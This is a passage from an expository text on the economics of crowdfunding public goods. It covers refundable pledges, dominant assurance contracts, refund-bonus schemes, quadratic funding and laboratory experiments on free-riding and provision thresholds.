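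A smaller gift may still reduce the assurance problem by making people less afraid of wasting their money. Without a refund, the project that needed three contributions of $24 from five people was worth giving to only if each of the others seemed at least 28 percent likely to give. If a seed gift replaces one of the three contributions, about 8 percent is enough. But the seed gift also makes free-riding worse, because people have more reason to leave the giving to others. In the better mixed equilibrium, the project's chance of success therefore falls slightly, from 87 to 82 percent.

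### Visible progress when pledges are refundable

A seed gift from outside the group brings the target closer without using up any member's willingness to pay. An early pledge from a member is different if the member pays only when the project succeeds. The table compares a gift of 14 from the town with an early pledge of 14 from the Coles.

| | Still needed | Most the Adlers would add | Most the Bakers would add | Most the Coles would add |
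|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After the town gives 14 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After the Coles pledge 14 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The Coles would gladly finish the collection themselves after the town's gift, but no family would close the gap alone after the Coles' pledge. The three families are then willing to add up to 21 between them towards the missing 11, which leaves 10 to spare. The margin was the same at the start, when they were willing to add 35 towards 25. The pledge therefore brings the total closer to its target without making the project more affordable.

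Cason and colleagues applied this reasoning to a crowdfunding campaign. Backers know only their own values and can pledge at any time while watching the running total. Their decisions depend only on that total, the time, their own value and what they have already pledged. Because everyone pays at the end, if at all, nobody gains or loses by pledging early rather than late.

Such a campaign can still have equilibria in which it fails. Cason and colleagues concluded that all the equilibria in which it might succeed give it the same chance of success, whether pledges come early or late.

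That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a project costs 1.2 and two people have private values that are uniform between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium where both wait until the last moment, each pledges 0.6 if their value is at least 0.6, and the project succeeds 16 percent of the time. In another, each pledges half their value plus about 0.23 if their value is at least 0.47, and the project succeeds 14 percent of the time. The proof assumes that pledges vary smoothly with people's values, which they don't in the first equilibrium. But the basic reasoning does not depend on this assumption. A refundable pledge reduces what others must raise and, by the same amount, what the person who made it is still willing to add.

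The argument also depends on the refund. If early givers cannot get their money back, their gifts bring the target closer without making them less willing to give again, as when Bob opened with $75. Cason and colleagues cite Kessing (2007) and Cvitanić and Georgiadis (2016), where an early contribution makes later ones more worthwhile. In a keep-it-all campaign, early progress could therefore encourage giving even if it did not change people's beliefs about each other.

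Cason and colleagues argue that if early pledges help an all-or-nothing campaign, it must be because of what backers infer from them about other people's intentions. Campaigns start slowly in equilibria where they fail, but also in some equilibria where most people pledge near the deadline. Backers who see a slow start may decide that others are free-riding and stop pledging. If enough of them stop, the campaign fails, which seems to confirm their belief. After a strong start, the same backers may expect others to keep pledging and so keep pledging themselves.

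Such backers are conditional cooperators: they give more when others give more. They consider the campaign's history as well as the sum still needed, because past pledges are evidence of whether others will cooperate. For this reason, Cason and colleagues later tested in the laboratory whether rewarding early pledges could get campaigns started.

### What an early gift reveals about the project

Early gifts can also attract later ones because the first donors know more about the project. An experienced donor may have visited a charity or read its accounts, and others may take that donor's gift as a sign that the charity is good. Potters et al. (2005) describe an equilibrium in which uninformed donors copy an informed one. The informed donor expects this and so gives whenever giving is efficient.

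Suppose two donors can each give $1 to a charity. Every dollar it receives is worth $0, $0.75 or $1.50 to each of them, with equal probability, and only the first donor knows which. If they give at the same time, the second donor expects a dollar to be worth only $0.75, so gives nothing. The first donor gives only if a dollar is worth $1.50.

Now suppose the second donor sees what the first one does. If the first gives and the second copies, each gets the benefit of two dollars for the price of one. The first donor therefore gains by giving when a dollar is worth $0.75 or $1.50, and loses when it is worth nothing. The second donor knows this, and can infer from a gift that a dollar is worth $1.125 on average, which makes copying worthwhile. Both now give in two of the three cases, including the $0.75 case, in which neither would have given before.

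In Varian's model, the first donor gives less so that the other will give more, whereas here the first donor has to give to persuade the other. Cason and colleagues set this explanation aside by assuming that all backers know what the project is worth to them. That condition is easier to create in a laboratory than on a crowdfunding site. When a real campaign attracts pledges after a strong start, backers may have become more confident in each other, in the project, or in both. Knowing who gave early can help separate these explanations. A pledge from the organiser's cousin reveals little about the project's quality, but it can still make others more confident that the campaign will reach its target.

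## Theory: contracts that pay contributors when a campaign fails

Even with a refund, people who expect a campaign to fail have no reason to pledge. Tabarrok proposes a refund bonus, an extra payment to those who pledged, made only if the campaign fails, which gives people who expect failure a reason to pledge.

### Tabarrok's contract

In Tabarrok's model, an organiser offers the same contract, called a dominant assurance contract, to each of *N* people. If at least *K* of them sign, every signatory pays *S* (for "succeed") and the organiser builds the project. If fewer than *K* sign, the organiser builds nothing and pays every signatory *F* (for "fail"). People who refuse neither pay nor receive money, but they benefit from the project if it goes ahead.

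Suppose ten households want a shared well that costs $600 and is worth $100 to each of them. The organiser sets *F* at $5, *S* at $90 and *K* at 10, so every household must sign. Each then faces these payoffs.

| | At least one other household refuses | All nine others sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | $5 | $10 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. Under the mayor's rule that everyone must sign up, a townsperson who expected someone else to refuse had no reason to walk to the town hall, but a bonus worth more than the effort of walking there gives them a reason to go.

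If all ten households reason like this, they all sign and the organiser never pays the $5. Tabarrok compared this to a guarantee for bank deposits. If depositors believe that everyone would be repaid in a bank run, they don't start one, so the guarantor never has to pay.

The organiser in this example collects $900 for a well that costs $600. The organiser could raise *S* to just under $100 and keep almost all of the $400 net value. Tabarrok expected competition between organisers to push the price down towards $60, although the households would first have to agree on which organiser to deal with. In either case, an organiser can profit only from a project that is worth more than it costs.

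Requiring every signature is still risky, and the organiser now bears part of the risk. If each household has a 95 percent chance of signing, the contract has a 40 percent chance of failing, which would leave the organiser owing up to $45. A developer who needs several adjoining plots has a similar problem when owners hold out. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), an experiment by Tabarrok and the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that a bonus for owners who agree to sell can reduce holdouts.

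### When fewer signatures are enough

Now suppose the organiser needs only seven signatures, with the same price and bonus. If five or fewer households have signed, any other household gains $5 by signing. If six have signed, a seventh gains $10 by completing the contract. So if no household chooses at random, the contract succeeds in every equilibrium, with exactly seven households signing and three free-riding. There are 120 ways to choose the seven.

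But signing is no longer a dominant strategy. A household that expects seven others to sign gets $100 by refusing and only $10 by signing. If the households can't decide which seven should pay, they may end up in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where each signs with a probability of about 46 percent. The well then goes ahead only 12 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent without the bonus, so the bonus helps a great deal but leaves most of the problem unsolved. Tabarrok mentioned the mixed equilibrium only in a note, and set it aside because an organiser who knew everyone's value would do best to require all ten signatures.

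The difficulty disappears if the organiser can exclude non-payers, as with a toll bridge. Signing is then a dominant strategy for any *K*, because a household that refuses always gets nothing.

The contract fails if it asks people to pay more than the project is worth to them. Suppose the well is worth only $80 to each household and the organiser asks for $90 from seven of them. Nobody wants to be the seventh to sign, but six households will sign to collect the $5 paid if the contract fails, so in equilibrium it falls one signature short.

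This happened to the writer Arjun Panickssery, who asked readers for $20 each towards a review of Steven Pinker's book *The Sense of Style* and promised to send back $25 if fewer than ten people paid. Nine paid, most of them after the blog Marginal Revolution publicised the offer, and each made $5. The result fits the theory of an overpriced contract, but a tenth reader who would have paid may not have heard of the offer in time.

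### A bonus in proportion to the pledge

Tabarrok's contract sets the same contribution for everyone. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014), people choose how much to pledge. The organiser announces a threshold *H* and sets aside a bonus fund *B*. If the total pledged, *G*, falls short of *H*, a person who pledged *g* gets it back plus *B* × *g*/*G* from the fund.

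This removes the failure equilibria, because no total below the threshold *H* is stable. At any such total, somebody can claim a larger share of the fund by pledging slightly more, still without reaching *H*. A lone contributor would already receive the whole fund and can't increase their share, but anyone else can claim part of it by pledging.

The bonus also limits how much people will pay. Suppose the pledges add up to exactly *H*. Someone who values the project at *v* and has pledged *g* gains *v* − *g*. By cutting the pledge very slightly, that person could make the campaign fail and collect almost *B* × *g*/*H* instead. They will leave the pledge alone only if *v* − *g* is at least as large as that bonus, which means that

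*g* ≤ *v* × *H*/(*H* + *B*).

Let *V* be the sum of everyone's values. The pledges must add up to *H*, so summing the limits gives *H* ≤ *V* × *H*/(*H* + *B*), or *B* ≤ *V* − *H*, which means the bonus fund must not exceed the project's net value. If it did, the group would have more to share from failure than from success, and no set of pledges would be an equilibrium. If the fund is within this limit, then in equilibrium the project always goes ahead and nobody receives a bonus (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*).

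The three families' playground costs 25 and is worth 5, 10 and 20 to them, so its net value is 10. With a bonus fund of 10, each family will pledge at most 25/35, or 5/7, of what the playground is worth to it. These limits are about 3.57, 7.14 and 14.29, and they add up to exactly 25. The only equilibrium is therefore for each family to pay its limit, and the playground is built. Zubrickas, in *The provision point mechanism with reward money*, had already described this size of fund, at which everyone pays the same share of their value. Economists call charges that match each person's benefit in this way Lindahl prices.

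But a fund of exactly that size leaves no room for error. The next table shows what happens if the families can pledge only whole numbers.

| Bonus fund | Most the Adlers, Bakers and Coles would pledge if they could pledge any amount | Funding equilibria | Failure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 10, 20 | 51 | 301 |
| 5 | 4.17, 8.33, 16.67 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.79, 7.58, 15.15 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.57, 7.14, 14.29 | 0 | 1 |

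With a fund of 5 or 8, the bonus works as the theory predicts. With a fund of 10, in the only equilibrium, the families pledge 3, 7 and 14, 1 short of the target. The Coles could add the missing 1 and be better off by 5, but they receive 5.83 from the bonus if the campaign fails, so they don't add it and the playground isn't built.

An organiser must also have a good estimate of the project's total value to everyone. If the Coles valued the playground at 12 instead of 20, its net value would be only 2, and even a fund of 5 would be too large. Zubrickas assumed no uncertainty about the total value, which is a strong assumption for a campaign aimed at strangers.

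### Raising money from strangers

Tabarrok also analysed his contract for people who know only their own values. Each person then signs if their value is above some cutoff *a*, which depends on the terms of the contract. He showed that the organiser's expected revenue, after paying any bonuses but before paying for the project, is

*a* × *K* × Pr(exactly *K* people sign).

The last term is there because signatories are pivotal only when exactly *K* people sign. Nobody can free-ride in that case, and even the least enthusiastic signatory would pay *a* to keep the project.

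Suppose 100 people each have a value equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1. If building the project costs nothing, the organiser does best with a cutoff of about 50 cents and a *K* of about 50. The organiser expects to raise the product of these, $25, times the 8 percent probability that exactly 50 people sign. That is about $2, from a project worth about $50.

Tabarrok wrote that expected profit in this example is proportional to *N*/2. A 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, pointed out that this is wrong, because the chance of exactly *K* signatures shrinks as the group grows. Tabarrok's own formula confirms that revenue grows only with the square root of *N*.

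| People | Average value of the project | Chance that exactly *K* people sign | Expected revenue | Revenue as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | 8% | $2 | 4% |
| 400 | $200 | 4% | $4 | 2% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | 0.8% | $20 | 0.4% |

Even a modest building cost makes success unlikely. By the same formula, if the organiser has to break even on average, a $5 project for 100 people has at most about a 38 percent chance of going ahead. A $10 project has at most roughly a 6 percent chance, although both projects are almost certain to be worth far more than they cost.

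Neither the bonus *F* nor the price *S* appears in the formula, because many combinations of the two lead to the same cutoff. With 101 people, for example, the organiser could charge 50 cents and promise a 50-cent bonus, or charge about 7 cents and promise no bonus. Either contract brings in $2 on average, but the first is far riskier because the organiser collects about $27 half the time and pays out about $23 the other half.

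In this setting, a bonus doesn't make people pay more, but it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. The 7-cent contract still has that equilibrium. The bonus therefore solves the assurance problem but leaves the free-riding that Mailath and Postlewaite found so damaging in large groups.

The outlook is much better when everyone is known to want the project. In the LessWrong post's example, values lie between $1 and $2, so the organiser can charge just under $1, require every signature and collect almost $100 from 100 people. In a similar example by Tabarrok, values cluster around 50 cents with a standard deviation of about 8 cents, and the organiser requires all 100 signatures at a cutoff of about 24 cents. Tabarrok put the chance of success above 99 percent, but his formula gives about 90 percent. Expected revenue is then about $22, which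 is still 11 times the revenue when values are spread evenly from $0 to $1. A dominant assurance contract therefore seems better suited to a trade association of similar firms than to a crowd of strangers.

### Who pays the bonus and who collects it

Tabarrok's organiser promises the bonus hoping to make a profit. Civic projects such as parks rarely make a profit, so later designs usually assume that a sponsor promises the bonus instead. In theory the sponsor never has to pay it, but the sponsor must still have the money ready and accept the risk that backers will not behave as the theory predicts. Tabarrok reported on Marginal Revolution in 2026 that refund bonuses work in the laboratory tests he has run with Cason and Zubrickas.

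The bonus also makes it riskier to use a campaign to test demand. The creator of an ordinary all-or-nothing campaign loses little if it fails, so they can launch one to find out whether anybody wants the project. An organiser who must pay a bonus on failure has to estimate demand beforehand. That may discourage some good projects with uncertain appeal, along with some bad ones.

Some people might pledge only to collect the bonus. Suppose a passer-by who has no use for the playground pledges 1, hoping the campaign will fail. If the bonus fund is 5 and the total ends up just short of 25, the passer-by gains about 0.20. If the campaign succeeds, they lose the whole 1. The pledge therefore pays only if failure seems more than 83 percent likely. It also counts towards the target, which makes failure less likely.

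That protection is weaker in the last seconds of a campaign with a visible running total. If the total is 20, a speculator can pledge 4, leave the campaign 1 short and collect a sixth of the fund. The main risk is that a second speculator also pledges, which could bring the campaign to its target and make both of them pay for a playground they don't want.

A contract can work without a sponsor if it penalises people who do not contribute. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, illustrates this with the original prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. Before the interrogation, they sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Both then stay silent, so neither serves the extra years. If such a contract takes effect only when everyone has signed it, nobody can lose by signing. But someone who expects another person to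 refuse also gains nothing by signing, as under the mayor's rule.

### People who dislike the project

A playground may be a nuisance to the family next door. That family can block the project by refusing to sign if everyone's signature is required. When fewer signatures are enough, its objection has no effect, because people can only add to the total.

*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2019) proposed giving a project's opponents a target of their own. Its example is a rubbish dump that some residents welcome and others want moved elsewhere. Each resident pledges money for or against the dump, and whichever side reaches its target first wins and pays. People on the losing side get their pledges back and share a bonus.

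Damle and colleagues proved that one of the two targets is reached in equilibrium. Their proof doesn't establish their further claim that the side with the larger total value will reach its target first. If both sides value the outcome at more than their targets, the result could depend on who happens to arrive early. Another question is who keeps the opponents' money when they win. If the organiser keeps it, anyone could make money by proposing a dump that nobody wants.

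### Bonuses that reward early pledges

Zubrickas assumed that everyone pledges at the same time. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, in *Crowdfunding Public Projects with Provision Point* (2016), pointed out that his bonus gives nobody a reason to pledge before the deadline on a website that shows a running total. If everyone else waits, no one can do better by pledging early. The campaign then depends on a last-minute rush, in which people can easily misjudge what the others will do.

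Their solution borrows from prediction markets, where people buy securities that pay out if a particular event happens. Each pledge also buys securities that pay $1 apiece if the campaign fails and nothing if it succeeds. The price starts at 50 cents and rises towards $1 as people buy more, so early pledges buy more securities than late ones. In one version, someone who pledges *x* when backers already hold *q* securities receives *r* more, where

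*x* = *b* ln(1 + *e*^((*q* + *r*)/*b*)) − *b* ln(1 + *e*^(*q*/*b*)).

The organiser chooses *b*, which controls how quickly the price rises. If the campaign fails, the backer gets *r* instead of a plain refund of *x*, so the bonus is *r* − *x*. For a campaign like the playground's, with a target of $25 and *b* set at 10, successive pledges of $5 would earn the following bonuses.

| Pledge of $5 | Securities received | Bonus if the campaign fails |
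|---|---|---|
| First | 8.32 | $3.32 |
| Second | 6.58 | $1.58 |
| Third | 5.85 | $0.85 |
| Fourth | 5.48 | $0.48 |
| Fifth | 5.28 | $0.28 |

Chandra and colleagues proved that there are equilibria in which everyone pledges on arrival and the campaign reaches its target. As with Zubrickas's bonus, the total on offer must be less than the net value. Here, *b* must be below the net value divided by ln 2, which is 14.4 when the net value is $10.

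The proof assumes that backers base any view of whether the campaign will succeed only on what they can see of its history. This matters because the bonus is worth something only if the campaign might fail. The theory predicts success, and backers who were certain of it would gain nothing by contributing early.

A formula with logarithms is also hard to explain to donors. In *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) proved that any bonus that rises with the size of the pledge and falls with delay can produce the same kind of equilibrium. They suggested three simpler rules. In their preferred one, a backer's share of the fund depends on the pledge plus a credit that shrinks by a constant factor from one backer to the next. If the first credit is 5 and the factor is one half, the credits are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on.

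The rule is also much cheaper to run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that charges users for each step of a calculation. Damle and colleagues estimated that it costs 21 units per pledge, compared with at least 407 for the prediction market.

In simulations with 25 computer players who learned by trial and error, the simple rule funded about as many projects as the prediction market when the bonus fund was moderate. But the simulated projects were worth 5, 10 or 20 times their targets on average, whereas the playground is worth only 1.4 times its cost. Damle and colleagues left the study of projects that are barely worth funding to later work.

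Another weakness of the credit is that it does not depend on how much the backer pledges. With a fund of 5 and a final total of 24, the first backer would collect a bonus of about 0.74 even for pledging a single cent. On a platform where backers are anonymous, one person could claim several of the early places by splitting a pledge between accounts.

### Referrals and beliefs

Some campaigns fail because the people who would contribute never hear about them. Suppose only the Adlers and Bakers know about the playground campaign. Together they value the playground at 15, so no refund bonus can get them to raise 25. In their paper on referrals, Chandra and colleagues proposed a second bonus for people whose referrals bring in pledges, also paid only if the campaign fails.

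The two bonuses have to fit within the project's net value, now counted across everyone who could be reached. If *n* people value the project, *d* is the longest chain of introductions needed to connect any two of them and *σ* is the upper limit on a single referral bonus, the condition is

*B* + *ndσ* < *V* − *H*.

If the Adlers know the Bakers and the Bakers know the Coles, *n* is 3 and *d* is 2. With a refund bonus fund of 4, the limit on a referral bonus must then be below 1. In a town of thousands, *nd* is so large that each referral bonus might have to be tiny. But supporters have another reason to spread the word, since the project is more likely to go ahead if more people know about it.

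Backers may also disagree about a campaign's chances, and the confident ones may free-ride because they think it will succeed without them. In their 2019 paper, Damle and colleagues proposed a two-phase campaign to address this. People first report whether they expect the project to go ahead, and a scoring rule that compares their answers with other people's gives them a reason to be honest. They then make their pledges. Whichever group predicted the outcome correctly shares a reward, which gives optimists more reason to pledge. However, pessimists now gain if the project fails, and the sponsor has to pay the reward whatever happens.

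Backers' confidence can also change during a campaign. Damle and Gujar (2024), in *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs*, modelled each backer's confidence as a random walk that rises or falls with news about the total pledged and the time remaining. They proved that, under certain conditions on how confidence changes, backers pledge as soon as they arrive, even without a bonus for doing so. As evidence that beliefs change, they plotted the pledges of two randomly chosen participants in a laboratory experiment. One kept pledging after the bonus period had ended, which could reflect growing confidence, but the participant may simply have wanted the project.

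### Quadratic funding

Under quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, a sponsor tops up people's gifts so that the project receives (√*g*₁ + √*g*₂ + … + √*g*ₙ)², where *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the individual gifts. If ten people give $4 each, the project receives $400, of which the sponsor pays $360. If one person gives $40, the sponsor adds nothing. With ten equal givers, an extra dollar from any one of them adds $10 to the total, which compensates for each giver's tendency to ignore the benefit to the other nine. In the earlier village library example, the ten neighbours would give $50 each and the library would reach its efficient size of $5,000, but the sponsor would have to contribute the other $4,500. Quadratic funding therefore needs a large outside subsidy when it succeeds, whereas the sponsor of a refund bonus expects to pay only if the campaign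 fails. Quadratic funding also addresses a different problem, which is that people give too little to goods that are useful in any amount. It does not reassure someone who expects to be the only giver, because a lone gift attracts no subsidy.

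## Laboratory experiments on free-riding, thresholds and refunds

Nobody can be certain that a failed campaign was worth funding, because only its backers know what the project would have been worth to them. In a laboratory, experimenters set the value of the public good by paying participants according to a fixed rule. They can then see when a group has passed up a gain, and change one rule at a time to find out why.

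### Giving when keeping pays more

John Ledyard described a simple version of the linear game in *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (Ledyard, 1994). Four students each receive $5. Each chooses how much of it to put in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. A student who gives *g* when the total is *G* leaves with 5 − *g* + *G*/2 dollars. If all four give everything, each leaves with $10, twice what they would have if nobody gave. But a student who keeps the $5 while the other three give theirs leaves with $12.50. Each dollar given returns only 50 cents to the giver, whatever the others do, so giving nothing is a dominant strategy.

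Experimenters call this 50 cents on the dollar the marginal per-capita return. It is what a player gets back from putting one more token in the common account, divided by what the player would have earned by keeping it. If the return is below 1, a selfish player gives nothing. If the return multiplied by the number of players is above 1, the group earns most when everyone gives everything.

According to Ledyard, groups in such a game typically give 40 to 60 percent of what they have. Some players give everything, some nothing and others an amount in between. He warned that the results are sensitive to the design. Even this simple game involves at least twelve design choices, such as whether players sit face to face and whether they may talk, and at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on giving for each.

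The size of the return also affects how much people give, although in theory it should not as long as it stays below 1. Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984), in *Divergent evidence on free riding*, compared returns of 0.3 and 0.75 and found much less free-riding at 0.75. Free-riding rose more often than it fell as players repeated the game, but the pattern was too irregular to support a statistical conclusion. Some players still gave in the tenth and final round, when they could no longer influence anyone's later choices.

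Experiments can also separate the effect of group size itself from the effect of a smaller return to each player. If a token in the common account is worth 3 tokens to the group, each player gets back 0.75 in a group of four but 0.3 in a group of ten. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group size effects in public goods provision*, found that larger groups gave less when the return fell in this way. When they held the return constant, the number of players made no reliable difference. These results support Olson's claim that people give less when their own share of the benefit is smaller, but not the broader belief that size alone makes groups worse at cooperating.

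In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) repeated the comparison with groups of up to 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom logged on to a computer every few days to make a decision and earned extra course credit instead of cash. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made no clear difference.

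Large groups may have done so well because a smaller share of their members had to give for the givers to come out ahead. At a return of 0.3, four people who each give a token get back 1.2 tokens each. In a group of four, that requires everyone to give, but in a group of 100, any four givers come out ahead whatever the other 96 do. If everyone gave everything, each player would gain 10 cents a round in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100. A radio broadcast resembles this game, but Olson's lobbying campaign does not, because its benefit to each firm shrinks as the number of firms grows.

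The largest groups, with 100 students each, gave 30 to 40 percent of their tokens as a whole, but the students who took part gave considerably more, because anyone who failed to log on counted as having given nothing. Roughly 35 to 45 percent of students failed to log on in each of the last five rounds. About the same proportion gave nothing in the tenth round, so most of the apparent free-riders had probably just not taken part. Absence can't explain the decline in small groups, however, because contributions followed almost the same path in Isaac and Walker's earlier cash sessions, where every player was present in the laboratory.

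### Why giving declines

One explanation is that many players are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr identified such players by asking each participant to fill in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average gift by the rest of the group. Any player's table could determine a real payment. About half of the players were conditional cooperators, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

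*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Some of the replications had sorted players by inconsistent criteria, so Thöni and Volk applied a single classification to all of them. Conditional cooperators were again the largest group, at about 62 percent of subjects, and free-riders were common.

Contributions can decline steadily in a group that mixes these two types, even if no one's attitude changes. Suppose three conditional cooperators and one free-rider play repeatedly, and each conditional cooperator gives the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. If the conditional cooperators start by giving 12 tokens each, each sees two gifts of 12 and one of 0, so they each give 8 in the second round. By the fifth round they each give about 2.4. In experiments, conditional cooperators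 also tend to give a little less than the others' average, so contributions would drift down even without free-riders.

The rival explanation is that players are confused at first and give less as they gradually learn that they earn most by keeping every token. Isaac, Walker and Thomas had already suspected that the people still giving in the tenth round were a core of players who were not entirely selfish, but they could not rule out that some were still learning.

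There is good evidence that confusion plays a part. In 2016 the biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported that many people filled in the table like conditional cooperators even when they knew the other players were computers, so they could not have been trying to be fair to anybody.

But confusion alone does not easily explain other evidence. Andreoni found in 1988 that giving jumped back up when groups unexpectedly learned they would play again, although the players had not forgotten what they had learned. In a 40-person cash session run by Isaac, Walker and Williams, all the players were experienced, yet they gave more than inexperienced groups playing for course credit. When experimenters vary the returns, conditional cooperators also tend to match others' gifts only where doing so makes the group better off, which suggests that they understand what the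 gifts achieve.

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave players different returns and changed them after every decision. They saw much more free-riding than earlier experimenters had, and contributions hardly declined over time. The changing returns may have drawn players' attention to their own payoffs or made it harder to tell whether a low contribution was selfish, so the result does not settle the question.

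Both explanations are probably right about some players. The difference matters to a fundraiser because someone who gave by mistake will stop once they understand the game, while a conditional cooperator may continue if other people do. Attentive players learn to give nothing in the linear game, but adding a threshold can make giving the most profitable choice.

### A target with a refund

Bagnoli and McKee published an early test of threshold games in 1991. Players chose how much to pledge and got their money back if the group missed its target. In the later rounds, the results nearly matched Bagnoli and Lipman's prediction that such groups always fund a worthwhile project. Groups of five failed only once in 35 rounds and groups of ten once in 20.

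Earlier rounds were less successful. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, list whole-session results for two of Bagnoli and McKee's groups, one of five players and one of ten. Within each group, all the players had the same endowment and value. The group of five reached its target in 86 percent of its 14 rounds and the group of ten in 64 percent.

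A group playing almost the same game in another experiment was much less successful. In Bagnoli and McKee's group of ten, each player had 11 tokens, the target was 25, and everyone earned 5 if the group reached it. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, kept the group size, target and reward the same but gave each player 10 tokens. Their group funded the good in only 4 of 25 rounds and in none of the last five.

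One possible reason is that Cadsby and Maynes had only one group in the room at a time. Bagnoli and McKee's groups could compare their contributions after each round, which may have encouraged them to compete. Most crowdfunding backers aren't trying to outdo another group of backers, although some campaigns have rivals. The difference could also be due to chance, since this comparison involves only two groups.

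### Forty-five groups of ten

Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 sessions of this kind with business and economics students. The players had 100 tokens between them in each round, and the target was 25, 50 or 75. Some groups got their contributions back if they missed the target, and others lost them.

The effect of a refund is clearest in two sessions with a target of 50 and a reward of 7.5 for each player. The good was worth 75 to the group, so its net value was 25. The group in session YC8, which had no refund, gave an average of 39 tokens per round in the first five rounds, 11.4 in the next five and 0.3 in the last five, and never reached the target. The group in session YCM3, which had a refund, averaged between 45 and 50 tokens per round throughout and reached the target in 7 of 25 rounds.

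The YC8 group lost about 290 tokens over the session and got nothing in return. The YCM3 group gained at most 25 tokens in each of its seven successful rounds and lost nothing in the others. A refund can therefore leave people better off even when they often miss the target.

The next table gives the results for all 25-round sessions in which the target was 50 and players could give any amount. Each number comes from one session.

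| Reward per player | Average giving in last five rounds, no refund | Average giving in last five rounds, refund | Rounds funded out of 25, no refund | Rounds funded out of 25, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.3, 0.0 | 49.2 | 0, 0 | 7 |
| 11 | 33.0, 10.4, 31.9 | 48.2 | 2, 1, 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 48.0, 7.0 | 53.4 | 9, 1 | 11 |
| 30 | 5.7, 50.9 | 50.3 | 1, 11 | 15 |
| 40 | 49.2, 50.8 | – | 9, 15 | – |

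Without a refund, groups with the same rules could get very different results. At a reward of 30, one group reached the target 11 times and another only once. In the less successful group, one player never gave anything and another gave an average of 0.36 tokens a round. These two free-riders may have been enough to make the other eight give up. With a refund, every group stayed close to the target.

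A larger reward increases giving mainly when there is no refund, because groups with a refund give almost enough even when the reward is small. But groups with a refund are so close to the target that a few more tokens can turn a failed round into a successful one. The reward therefore affected the number of successful rounds about as much with a refund as without one.

### Near misses

Two other refund sessions had a target of 75 tokens and a reward of 10. One of these groups pledged an average of 73.8 tokens in its last five rounds but missed the target in all five. It met the target twice in the whole session, as did a comparable group that had no refund and was giving almost nothing by the end.

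These near misses don't look like the failure equilibria in the theory. At 73.8 tokens, the average player was pledging about 7.4 for a good worth 10 to them, so they would have gained by supplying the missing 1.2 tokens alone. But players could not see the total until the round was over, and each could hope that someone else would make up the shortfall. Cadsby and Maynes concluded that players still try to free-ride by giving less when there is a refund, but the refund stops the others from responding by giving nothing for fear of losing their money.

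Groups often reached an equilibrium by hitting the target exactly and then moved away from it, especially when players had given unequal amounts. Cadsby and Maynes suggested that some players cut their contributions to make others give more. Players also left equilibria in which nobody gave, presumably to get the group contributing again.

People who cannot talk to each other can most easily agree on an equal split. In the sessions that ended up closer to the target than to zero, 45 percent of players began by giving exactly their equal share. By the last five rounds only 24 percent did so, as players adjusted to what the others were giving.

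In another 12 sessions, players had to give all 10 of their tokens or none, so the ten players could not split a target of 50 equally and needed five of them to contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed this kind of game. In the last five rounds, groups gave about 11 tokens fewer than when players could choose any amount. The refund helped here too. At a reward of 30, the group with a refund funded the good in 10 of 25 rounds, while two groups without one funded it in 1 and 2 rounds. With a large reward of 85, a group without a refund funded it in 23 rounds.

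### When a refund matters most

After allowing for differences in reward, Cadsby and Maynes estimated that a refund raised giving in the last five rounds by about 24 tokens when the target was 50 and about 60 when it was 75. When the target was 25, the estimate was only 7, which could easily have been due to chance. Raising the target discouraged groups without a refund but had no clear effect on groups with one. This makes sense because a higher target requires people to risk more money only when there is no refund.

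These estimates fit Cartwright and Stepanova's finding that a refund helps only when people have little money relative to the threshold. Cadsby and Maynes's groups always had 100 tokens, so a higher threshold made their endowments smaller relative to it. If an equal share is a small part of what most people have, groups may reach the threshold without a refund, so a refund has less room to help.

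The reward also matters, though. At the lowest target and a reward of 5, a 25-round group without a refund gave only 3.3 tokens in its last five rounds, compared with 22.2 in the group with a refund. Neither group funded the good in any of those rounds, but the refund made a large difference to how much money they lost. Cadsby and Maynes had only three refund sessions at this target, too few to show that a refund has no effect there.

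### Why earlier studies seemed to conflict

In 1989 Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker reported an experiment in which groups of four had to give at least 108, 216 or 248 tokens before anyone benefited. Without a refund, the level of the target made no apparent difference by the later rounds. With a refund, groups did much better at the two higher targets. In 1992 Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport found that, in games without a refund, groups became less successful as the target rose.

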